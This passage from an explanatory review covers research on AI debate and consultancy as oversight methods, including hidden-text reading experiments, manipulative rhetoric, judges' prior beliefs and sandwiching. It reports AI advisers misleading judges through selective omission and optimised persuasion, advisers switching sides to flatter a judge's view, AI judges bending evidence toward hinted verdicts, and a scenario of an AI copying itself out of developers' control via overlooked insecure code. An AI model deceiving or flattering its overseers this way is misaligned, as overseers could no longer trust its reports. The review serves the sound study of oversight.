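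People can also learn whom to trust without getting better at judging arguments. Jones and colleagues had participants talk to an AI adviser about five questions. Those who were told the correct answer after each conversation went on to follow a consistently helpful AI 67 percent of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21 percent of the time. Those who weren't told followed the helpful AI 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent.

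### What the AI gains by arguing for the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of whether an oversight method works. They consider a method in which the AI chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly choose the truth, so the judge would be highly accurate without checking anything.

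They propose measuring what the AI gains by arguing for the truth. Suppose developers train an AI to make judges believe it. If the truth earns a higher score than a falsehood, training should favour honesty. Their agent score difference is

$$\text{ASD}=\ln p_{\top}-\ln p_{\bot},$$

where $p_{\top}$ is the probability a judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and $p_{\bot}$ is the probability a judge gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that. With the example's figures of 0.8 and 0.6, which they also happen to use as an illustration, the difference is 0.29. A judge who simply guesses scores zero, because neither answer pays better.

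The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to one. They do in a debate where two identical debaters speak simultaneously, because both debaters' scores come from the same transcript. The agent score difference is then the judge's log-odds on the truth. If a debate led the judges in the example to put 70 percent on the truth, the difference would be $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. Compared with the single adviser, accuracy would rise from 60 to 70 percent, the truth advantage would double to 40 points, and the agent score difference would nearly triple. The debate would score higher on all three measures, but how much better it looked would depend heavily on the measure.

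Logarithms again cause problems near zero, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on Brier scores in their experiments. Their formula simplifies to $2(p_{\top}-p_{\bot})$, twice the truth advantage with probabilities in place of votes. They tested it on 100 school mathematics problems, with a weak AI model as the judge. The judge scored about 1.24 with no help, 1.37 to 1.42 after debates, and 0.28 to 0.37 after consultancy, in which it could question a single adviser. By their formula, the truth advantage fell from about 62 points without help to between 14 and 18 points after consultancy. This was a small trial with one judge model, and the result may not hold for people.

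Researchers often call debate a success when judges do better with it than with consultancy. But the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so the comparison mostly confirms that hearing both sides is better than often hearing only the wrong one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task tested. Compared with letting the judge answer directly, debate did better on tasks where the judge couldn't see the source text, but results on the other tasks were mixed. Direct answering is a weak baseline when the judge can't see the text, because the judge then has little information.

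In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed a harder baseline, in which developers train the adviser to be as convincing as possible and let it choose its side. If the truth is easier to defend, even an adviser trained only to persuade should learn to choose it. The AI in the example convinces 80 percent of judges when it argues for the truth and 60 percent when it argues for a falsehood, so it would always choose the truth, and anyone who adopted its choice would always be right. If the same AI were assigned a side at random, judges would be right 60 percent of the time.

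A commenter on the proposal doubted that truth has this advantage when a judge who isn't an expert hears only one side. Such a judge might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and an equally plausible one that it is irrational. If falsehoods were more convincing, a dishonest adviser free to choose its side would mislead the judge every time, while one assigned a side at random would argue for the truth half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add that results from open consultancy depend heavily on how today's models behave, which may be a poor guide to how more capable ones will behave.

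An average truth advantage cannot settle this dispute, because the average can favor the truth even if lying wins over more judges on some questions. Suppose that on half the questions in the example, the truth wins over 90 percent of judges and the falsehood 30 percent, while on the second half the truth wins over 70 percent and the falsehood 90 percent. The averages are still 80 and 60 percent, but an AI trained to win would argue for the falsehood on the second half, and 90 percent of judges would believe it each time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at the worst agent score differences as well as the average, since a single piece of insecure code that a judge misses could be enough for an AI to copy itself out of its developers' control.

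## Debate and consultancy when the judge cannot see the evidence

Much of the evidence on debate and consultancy comes from a reading test in which only the advisers see the short story. The judge has to answer a question about it using only what the advisers write. Anyone who has read the story can check the answer, so researchers can easily count the judge's mistakes.

### A story the judge cannot read

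The stories and questions come from QuALITY, a public dataset for testing reading comprehension. Most of the stories are old science fiction, about 5,000 words long. People who had read a whole story wrote multiple-choice questions about it, and other people answered them, some with unlimited time and some with 45 seconds to skim the story. For debate experiments, researchers keep the questions that everyone with unlimited time got right and most of the skimmers got wrong. They also cut the four options to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

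*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) includes an example about an alien ship that is carrying off a group of humans. The question is what the ship mainly cares about. The right answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. The writers defending each answer quoted the same passage, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but a judge who sees only the arguments does not know that.

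In later versions, software compares every quotation with the story and marks exact matches, and judges learn to trust only those. Without this check, a dishonest adviser could invent a scene and the judge could not tell.

Withholding the text lets experimenters get an informed benchmark without hiring specialists who know more law or chemistry than the judge. The judge lacks only half an hour's reading, which the people who built the dataset have already done. The benchmark also comes close to the counterfactual test, because it approximates what the same judge would have concluded after reading the story. The match isn't perfect, since readers with unlimited time choose the official answer to the harder questions about 89 percent of the time. Because the stories are fiction, judges can't answer from what they already know.

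In this design, consultancy tests for manipulation. When the coin assigns the false answer, the consultant has to lead the judge away from what the story shows, usually by quoting some real lines and leaving out others. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) intended consultancy as a worst case of training on human judgments (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which can reward answers that merely sound true. Debate is the proposed remedy, because an opponent who has read the same story can quote the lines that a dishonest debater leaves out.

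The share of judges who accept the false answer measures how often the consultant misled them. To learn how the consultant did so, researchers have reviewed the transcripts of those cases.

### Short debates did not help

The first experiments gave the judge limited access to the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers in at most 500 characters, supported by up to three excerpts from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers chose between the answers, with 90 seconds to look through the story. Sometimes they had only the story, sometimes they also had the excerpts, and sometimes they had both the excerpts and the arguments. Workers were most accurate with the story and excerpts, and adding the arguments did not help.

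One possible reason was that the two writers never answered each other. The follow-up study therefore added a round of counterarguments. It gave 16 selected judges five minutes for each decision. They were right 74.8 percent of the time with just the story and excerpts, 72.8 percent when they also had the opening arguments, and 72.2 percent when they had the counterarguments too. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

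Michael and colleagues suspected that judges who could skim the story had little reason to weigh the arguments carefully. They also thought that a writer who knows the exchange will end after one reply risks less by lying than one who may have to defend the lie for as long as the judge has doubts. So they hid the story completely and let the judge decide when to end the exchange.

### Skilled human liars

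Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers, and people switched between judging and debating. The judge first stated how likely they thought each answer was. The debaters then posted opening statements simultaneously. After that, everyone took turns, and the judge could ask questions. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. A lone consultant got twice as much, so that judges in both procedures saw a similar amount of text per round. GPT-4, then a new model, replaced the human advisers in some sessions.

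Over 413 sessions, judges were right 84 percent of the time after human debates and 74 percent after human consultancies. The ten-point difference was only narrowly statistically significant ($p=0.04$). The comparison also wasn't fully randomized, because the researchers introduced consultancy partway through the project, when the mix of participants had changed. With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges were right 78 percent of the time after debate and 80 percent after consultancy, too close to show a difference.

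Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40 percent of the time. Judges in this experiment usually started out close to 50–50, and someone guessing would have picked the false answer half the time, so judges did a little better than chance even when the consultant was lying. This is perhaps because they knew that half the consultants were lying and because every real quotation gave them some true information.

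The damage is clearer in the judges' confidence. Their score was

$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50 percent and stops at once scores −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, while judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, so they would have scored better by admitting ignorance at the start. Part of the shortfall is the charge for extra rounds, and the rest comes from misplaced certainty. Someone who always claims to be 95 percent sure and is right 74 percent of the time averages −1.18 before paying for any rounds. An overseer who knows that she doesn't know can look for more evidence, and one who has become confidently wrong probably won't.

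GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of false answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it defended the false answer and only 74 percent of the time when it defended the true one. Its lean effect was therefore about −13 points, so its support for an answer made judges less likely to choose it. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who caught the model in a clumsy lie could tell which side it was on, whereas an honest consultant never gave them such a clear signal. They also warn that the model's training to be helpful and honest may have made it bad at this role, and that they might not have found the best instructions for it. The result describes one model from 2023 and is a poor basis for expecting AI advisers to be harmless.

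In 52 percent of the mistaken human consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debates, the most common problem was an honest debater overlooking useful evidence, which happened in 46 percent of the mistakes. Each percentage is based on only about 25 mistakes, but the researchers expected greater skill to make consultancy worse and debate better.

### More persuasive debaters and more persuasive consultants

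*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested that expectation by making AI advisers more persuasive. The main technique was to have a model write up to 16 versions of each argument. A second model, which like the judge couldn't see the story, then picked the version it found most convincing, whether or not it was true.

Debates and consultancies each ran for three rounds, with the same total number of words. In the final test with people, 21 judges made 953 decisions on 47 questions. The table compares their results with those of Michael and colleagues. It also includes the test in which GPT-4-Turbo, the model that played the advisers, was the judge.

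| Advisers | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No adviser | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, 2023 | Humans | 84% | 74% | not tested | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Humans | 78% | 80% | not tested | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | Humans | 88% | 78% | 60% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% | 92.5% |

Because this study included judges with no adviser, Khan and colleagues could measure how much of the distance to the informed benchmark each procedure covered:

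$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{accuracy with the advisers}-\text{accuracy alone}}{\text{accuracy with the story}-\text{accuracy alone}}.$$

For the AI judge in the table, debate recovers about 62 percent of the gap and consultancy about 13 percent. For human judges, debate recovers 97 percent if people who read the story would score 89 percent, and 70 percent if they would score 100 percent. The researchers didn't test such readers themselves and regarded 89 percent as a minimum, so the 97 percent figure is probably too high.

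AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Selection had helped the consultants more when they were defending the false answer. The researchers attribute this to the models' earlier training, which had already made them good at defending true answers and so left more room for improvement in defending false ones. In a debate, selection improves both sides, and the debater with the true answer has better arguments to select from.

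A smaller trial with people was consistent with this. Two weaker models were less persuasive as consultants, and human judges were less accurate after watching them debate, though the debates used a different set of questions.

The transcripts of the human judges' mistakes resemble those from 2023. In 74 percent of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to draw key evidence out of a consultant defending the false answer. The judge had gone along with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence in only 14 percent. Most of the mistakes came from skilful omission, which is deceptive even if every quotation is genuine. Asking harder questions didn't solve the problem, because a judge who gets no contrary evidence can't tell from the conversation whether the consultant is hiding it or there is none.

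The finding about persuasive debaters has proved less secure than the one about consultants. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, which used the same reading task with models based on Claude 2, reports no strong relation between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, stronger debaters made judgments only slightly more accurate, and the advantage of arguing for the true answer didn't clearly grow with debater strength except on tasks with a text hidden from the judge.

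### AI judges and advisers that choose their own answer

That last study, from Google DeepMind, replaced the human judges with AI models, most of them weaker than the debaters. This made it possible to run nine tasks with 128 questions each, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Three of the tasks hid a text from the judge. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but its advantage over a judge working alone was clearest on those three tasks. Three of the four judge models, all but the weakest, did better on them after a debate than on their own. Every judge did better still when it could read the text.

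The researchers also examined open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. For this, they used only the existing consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The consultant's choice was right on 88 percent of the questions with a hidden text, 84 percent of the text questions without one and 71 percent of the questions with images. Judges found the consultant about as convincing when its choice was wrong as when it was right.

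Open debate worked in the same way, with one debater defending the model's own choice and an opponent attacking it. Judges rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate overall after open consultancy than after open debate.

Accuracy might be the wrong measure here, as an invented example shows. Suppose an adviser chooses correctly on 88 of 100 questions. In open consultancy, judges accept 90 percent of its choices, whether right or wrong, so they are correct on about 80 questions and catch about one of the 12 errors. In open debate, judges accept 85 percent of the right choices and reject 40 percent of the wrong ones, so they are also correct on about 80 questions but catch about five errors. Someone who only wants correct answers has no reason to prefer either procedure. An overseer looking for an AI's errors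 should prefer debate, and so should a developer who plans to train the AI on the verdicts, because approving errors reinforces them.

In *Open consultancy*, Roger gave his method a 70 percent chance of beating debate on the QuALITY stories. The hidden-text results are some evidence for this, but they don't fairly test his proposal, which relies on training the adviser to be convincing. The DeepMind consultant had no such training and mostly chose the answer it believed, so its judges did well largely by agreeing with a model that was usually right.

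### Whether a quotation settles the matter

A verified quotation can often settle an argument about a story, but it can rarely settle one about whether a piece of software is safe. Critics of the hidden-text design object that it tests a gap in what each side has read, whereas a very capable AI will also reason better than people do. Giving judges the missing facts doesn't close that second gap, because they can have every line of a proof and still be unable to follow it.

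Khan and colleagues' own results lend the objection some support. They ran debates and consultancies in which the advisers could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore helped the side with the false answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* highlights this result and questions whether people supervising superhuman systems will have anything as convenient as a quotation checker. It also notes that extra rounds of debate didn't help on the QuALITY stories. If debate works by letting debaters point out each other's errors, as the theory supposes, extra rounds should have helped.

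Part of the reason for studying gaps in information rather than ability is practical. Khan and colleagues had tried a gap in ability, with Claude 2 judging debates between GPT-4 debaters on exam questions, and found no benefit. A judge who already has the information can ignore the debate, and the models of the time often gave up when told to defend a false answer to that kind of question. A long story contains enough incidental lines to support a believable lie. The Anthropic update says that gaps in ability are probably closer to what overseers will eventually face, but that gaps in information should involve similar dynamics and be easier to study first.

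Michael and colleagues also defend the design on its merits, arguing that a judge who can't see the text is in much the same position as a person listening to AI systems that know far more than she does. They left out questions that a reader could answer from a sentence or two, and judges in their human debates saw only 3.5 percent of the story on average. Khan and colleagues add that any useful form of debate will probably rest on evidence the judge can check, such as trusted sources or experimental data.

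The practical reply is a good reason to start with stories, but it doesn't show that the results carry over to other problems. The defence on the merits is stronger, because quotations are less conclusive than the objection implies. In the alien ship case, no single line proves that the story contains no bounty hunters. Khan and colleagues judged that the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26 percent of the mistaken debates.

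But gaps in reasoning allow a kind of deception that the stories hardly test. Michael and colleagues describe earlier OpenAI debates about physics puzzles, in which a dishonest debater could build a long, many-step argument. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could say confidently which step had failed. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in their own debates. The hidden-text experiments are therefore much better evidence about advisers who leave out information than about advisers who hide a mistake in a complicated argument.

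Later studies have also found that debate helps judges more than consultancy with assigned sides does. On hard questions in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were right 65.7 percent of the time after debates and 56.7 percent after single-adviser consultancies. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which used no hidden text, people became more accurate after debates but not after consultancies.

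That lead is still measured against a weak baseline. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, add that some of the gain on QuALITY may come from retrieving evidence rather than from checking it better. They used open consultancy as their baseline, on coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. A single written critique helped about as much as a longer exchange.

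## Debate when judges hold prior beliefs or rhetoric is manipulated

Judges in the hidden-text debates usually started near 50–50, because few people have opinions about the plot of a science-fiction story they haven't read. But overseers will often have a view before the debate starts. An engineer who has already decided that a system is safe will read a debate about its safety differently from one who has just watched it fail. To study debates in which the main obstacle is the judge's own thinking, some researchers chose questions on which people already held views, and others rewrote the arguments to exploit weaknesses in human judgment.

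### Contested claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether home-made cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Their general views on COVID-19 helped little with such details. Before hearing from an AI, mainstream judges assessed about 64 percent of claims correctly and sceptics about 61 percent.

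GPT-4o played the advisers, who could cite relevant sources, and each session lasted three rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancies.

Consultants had a large effect on judges, and it was almost equally strong in both directions. In the published subgroups combined, accuracy rose from 62 to 84 percent when the consultant argued for the truth and fell from 61 to 37 percent when it argued for the falsehood. The consultants' truth advantage was about 21 points, roughly what would be expected from the judges' prior beliefs alone, since about 61 percent already favoured the true answer. The advantage is therefore not clear evidence that the truth was easier to defend.

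False arguments were most damaging to judges who started with the correct answer. Half of these judges abandoned that answer when a consultant argued against it. Debate offered some protection, at least to mainstream judges, who switched from the correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancies.

Debate's lead over consultancy was 15 points among mainstream judges and less than 5 among sceptics. However, when Rahman and colleagues tested whether the effect of debate differed between the groups, the result was compatible with no difference (odds ratio 1.55, 95 percent interval 0.87 to 2.74). The study is good evidence that debate beat consultancy overall, but weak evidence about which judges debate helps most, or whether people who trust scientific authority are easily misled by an AI that cites papers.

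### Unfamiliar claims about science

Most people had already heard a good deal about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) instead used topics that most people know little about. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten topics, including quantum computers, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then gave up.

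Participants first said whether they thought humans had ever built supersonic aircraft. This split them into two roughly equal groups, one with a true general belief and one with a false one. They then chose between the two specific statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each person judged only one debate. The debaters used only the model's general knowledge and had no hidden text.

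Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate, a statistically significant gain, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after consultancy. The study's 507 human judgments were divided among five procedures, and the gain after debate comes from just 92 people. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people. Everyone in the last two rows read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others.

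| Procedure | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 39 | 16 | 18 | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 | 4 | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 66 | 80 | 21 | 7 | 56 → 66 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 53 | 57 | 18 | 14 | 63 → 71 |

Consultancy changed a larger share of minds than debate, but misled about as many people as it corrected. It also raised confidence the most. Among the 92 people in the main debate group, 35 percent of those who had been wrong switched, compared with 11 percent of those who had been right. In consultancy, the shares were 41 and 44 percent.

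The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. The debate group started well below chance, so some of the rise may come from people guessing again and landing closer to chance. Its final accuracy was only nine points above the consultancy group's, a gap that could easily be chance with groups this small. Across all 324 people who read a debate about the statement they were judging, accuracy rose less, from 48 to 59 percent. That figure is more reliable because 58 people switched to the right answer and only 25 switched to the wrong one.

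People who began with a false general belief improved the most in the main debate group, from 20 to 44 percent correct, but that is still below the 50 percent expected from guessing. These subgroups were too small for the difference between them to be reliable.

The rules also made lying unusually hard. Each debater had to argue consistently from a general position, so the one defending the false statement about supersonic policy had to maintain that no reliable supersonic aircraft existed. Its opponent could refute this just by mentioning Concorde. A debater free to choose how to lie would have picked a position that was harder to refute.

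Some of the known answers are also less reliable than the design requires, because the researchers wrote the statements and had no specialists check them. For example, they count "3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs" as true, but a bioengineer might reply that printing tissue is different from making a working organ.

The researchers also tested whether a debate about one claim improves judgment on related ones. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, and the researchers concluded that the benefit of debate transfers. The evidence for this is weak, because the result isn't significantly better than guessing and the group's earlier accuracy of 50.6 percent was on a different question.

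The paper's main argument for transfer is that 58.4 percent is close to the 57.6 percent in the ordinary debate group, but with groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because a debate that mentions Concorde's passenger service also reveals the answers to several other questions about supersonic flight, so readers could get those right without revising any broader belief.

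### Juries of people and of AI models

To test whether juries are more reliable than individual judges, the researchers sorted 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three after the fact. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the highest final accuracy of any procedure with human judges. After the debate, the two voting methods differed by only two groups out of 72, which is too small a difference to decide which method to use.

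Most of the improvement came from the debate and not from voting. If each of three judges is right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

At the pooled accuracy of 58.6 percent, this gives 62.8 percent, so voting adds about four points. At an individual accuracy of 45 percent, the same formula gives a group accuracy of 42.5 percent. Voting strengthens the judges' existing tendency, so if a manipulative argument pushed most of them toward the wrong answer, a vote would make the result worse.

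Discussion helped even less. When people talked in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, their accuracy fell from 63.0 to 62.2 percent while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who discussed the debate with two AI models improved from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, a gain that could be due to chance.

AI judges gave mixed results over more than 75,000 decisions. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The larger models probably knew most of the answers from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

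To imitate mistaken people, the researchers instructed some AI judges to hold a false general belief but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. Among these judges, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the two instructions may conflict. A model that keeps the assigned belief may just be following the first instruction, so these results are a poor guide to how mistaken people respond to debate.

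AI juries of seven were no more accurate than juries of three. Requiring three copies of one model to agree lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. But discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven that combined different models and assigned personalities.

Access to evidence doesn't necessarily protect AI judges from their expectations. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that could run code and inspect another AI system's work. The judges collected the correct evidence but reinterpreted it to fit a preferred verdict when their instructions hinted at one.

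### Manipulative rhetoric in detective debates

Liu and colleagues at Brown University changed how debaters presented their arguments, not what judges believed beforehand. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most strongly suspected. Both debaters knew the full story, but judges saw only the debate. The debaters opened by setting out facts from the story and were instructed not to invent evidence.

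The researchers produced 68 debates, four of which were plain. In each of the other 64, one debater used one of four rhetorical styles: excessive length, technical vocabulary, repeated appeals to an early framing of the case, or faulty reasoning that sounds plausible. The debater accusing the culprit used the style in half of these 64 debates, and the debater accusing the innocent suspect used it in the other half.

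Having both the truthful debater and the liar use each style separates the style's influence on judges from the correctness of the answer being defended. If only liars had used the rhetoric, a drop in judges' accuracy could mean either that it helps any debater or that it helps only those defending falsehoods. If only truthful debaters had used it, a rise in accuracy might mean that the new wording made the evidence clearer. A style that wins votes regardless of the truth should raise accuracy when the truthful debater uses it and lower accuracy by a similar amount when the liar does.

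The results followed that pattern. The published figures imply that judges were right about 60 percent of the time when the rhetoric supported the true accusation and 43 percent when it supported the false one. These average to about 52 percent, close to the 51 percent in the plain debates, so overall accuracy alone would not have revealed the rhetoric's effect.

The analysis covered 369 judges, who each read one debate, and 297 of them read a manipulated one. On average, the rhetoric shifted verdicts by 8.6 points toward the side using it, which is half the full lean effect. The researchers had preregistered this pooled estimate as their main test. The estimates for single styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but each came from about 75 judges and none was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which styles work. The longest speeches had the largest estimate, but they also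 contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect may be ordinary persuasion.

Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect on AI judges. Six models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6-point shift is therefore probably larger than unselected rhetoric of the same kind would produce. A real adversary could make a similar selection, though, by testing many versions of an argument on simulated judges before showing one to a person.

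A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the rhetoric. The researchers rewrote one debater's speeches but left the other's as they were in the plain debate, so the opponent never pointed out that an argument was padded or fallacious. Debate is supposed to protect the judge through such objections. Without them, the study tested people's susceptibility to rhetoric more directly than it tested debate.

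The raw verdicts also favored the first speaker overall. It won 71 percent of them in plain debates, 67 percent when it used the rhetoric, and 50 percent when the second speaker used it. On these figures, rhetoric helped only the second speaker, but the 71 percent is uncertain because the plain debates had only 72 judges.

Liu and colleagues also report a large advantage for speaking first. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful debater opened and 41 percent when the liar did. But each story had the same speaking order in every version, with the truthful debater opening in two stories and speaking second in the other two. Accuracy ranged from 29 percent on one story to 72 percent on another, so the apparent advantage may just reflect which stories were easier.

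About 30 percent of the judges of manipulated debates correctly identified which side had used the rhetoric. These judges chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but they were asked about it after giving their verdicts, and people who have just rejected an argument may be quicker to call it biased. Judges who said they were familiar with the style in their debate resisted it no better than others.

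### Debaters that argue against their own beliefs

All these experiments assigned the debaters' sides. That would be a fair test of whether truth is easier to defend if models argued equally well for claims they accept and claims they reject. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that models may argue better for claims they accept.

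Researchers asked four models 300 moral and political questions with no agreed answer, repeating and rewording each one. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave the same answer each time the question was reworded, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated each other on both sides of every question, with a smaller model as judge. All four won more often when they defended their own answer.

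Oddly, when another AI model compared individual arguments without knowing which model believed what, it rated those that went against a model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one rejects takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments. A simpler explanation is that the judge shared many of the debaters' opinions. When both debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85 percent of the time, whichever models were arguing. A judge that already agreed with a position might vote for it even when the case against it was better written. The experiment had no human judges, so it can't show whether people would respond the same way.

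If the finding holds for factual questions, it makes a truth advantage harder to interpret. Suppose a model persuades 70 percent of judges when it argues for the truth and 55 percent when it argues for a falsehood. The gap may arise because truth is easier to defend, or because the model argues badly against the answer it would give itself. In the second case, the advantage would shrink for a system that had become good at lying, or one whose own answer was the falsehood. Google DeepMind's experiments with open consultancy give some reason to worry, since judges found the adviser about as convincing when the answer it had chosen was wrong as when it was right.

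Letting advisers choose their side creates a different problem, which is that they may side with the judge. When Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone who disagreed with the model's answer, the models often switched sides to defend the judge's presumed view. An adviser that did this would mostly confirm what an overseer already thought, so the overseer's mistakes would go uncorrected.

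### Weighing the October 2026 studies

The Buenos Aires and Brown studies are compatible. The Buenos Aires researchers measured how people's answers changed after a debate. The Brown researchers compared versions of the same debate with the rhetoric on different sides, and didn't ask judges for their opinions beforehand. Debate could therefore help people on average and still reward manipulation.

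The pooled gain from debate in Buenos Aires was about 10 points, close to the 8.6-point shift from rhetoric at Brown. If the same shift applied to the science debates, a liar who was the only one using such rhetoric would cancel most of the gain. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, and debaters trained to win would probably both adopt whatever rhetoric worked. Neither study tested a debate in which both sides used it.

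The Brown study gives cleaner evidence of cause and effect because it mainly compares versions of the same debates, and the researchers chose the test in advance. The Buenos Aires study covers far more questions, with 100 pairs of statements compared with the Brown study's four stories. Their designs bias the results in opposite directions. Under the Buenos Aires rules, liars had to stick to claims that were easy to refute, which probably exaggerates the benefit of debate. The Brown study probably exaggerates the danger of rhetoric because opponents could not object to it.

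The type of question may also explain part of the difference. One mention of Concorde can settle whether supersonic passenger aircraft existed, but a detective story gives both suspects a plausible motive and leaves the judge to weigh the clues. At Brown, judges whose explanations relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, and the rest 46 percent. Most of these explanations came from the two easier stories, so the result is only weak evidence that debate works best when one side can point to a decisive fact.

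The studies differ most on whether to trust confident judges. In the science debates, accuracy rose from 61 percent to 74 percent when the researchers kept only the judgments with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100. In the detective debates, judges who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the rhetoric. Confidence-weighted voting, the most accurate procedure for human judges in Buenos Aires, could therefore give extra weight to the judges the rhetoric had misled.

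## Giving judges more time, web search and AI help

Experimenters who want better-informed judgments usually give judges more time, a search engine or an AI assistant. Overseers facing a hard question would probably use the same aids. If these aids don't make people more accurate, overseers can't rely on them, and experimenters shouldn't treat judgments made with them as an informed benchmark.

### Sandwiching

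In 2021, Cotra proposed testing oversight methods on tasks where an AI system is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than specialists. In one example, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model trained on large amounts of both medical research and misinformation. They can question or retrain the model however they like but can't consult doctors, who check the advice only at the end. Cotra called this sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of the two groups. The non-experts stand in for future overseers, and the experts' informed judgment serves as the benchmark.

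Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first test in a simplified form. Participants could talk to the AI but not retrain it, and known answers replaced the experts. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. Others came from QuALITY, the dataset used in the hidden-text debates, but these participants could see the story and had five minutes to answer.

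| | Exam questions | Stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| AI alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the AI, confidence-weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Expert benchmark | 90% | 94% |

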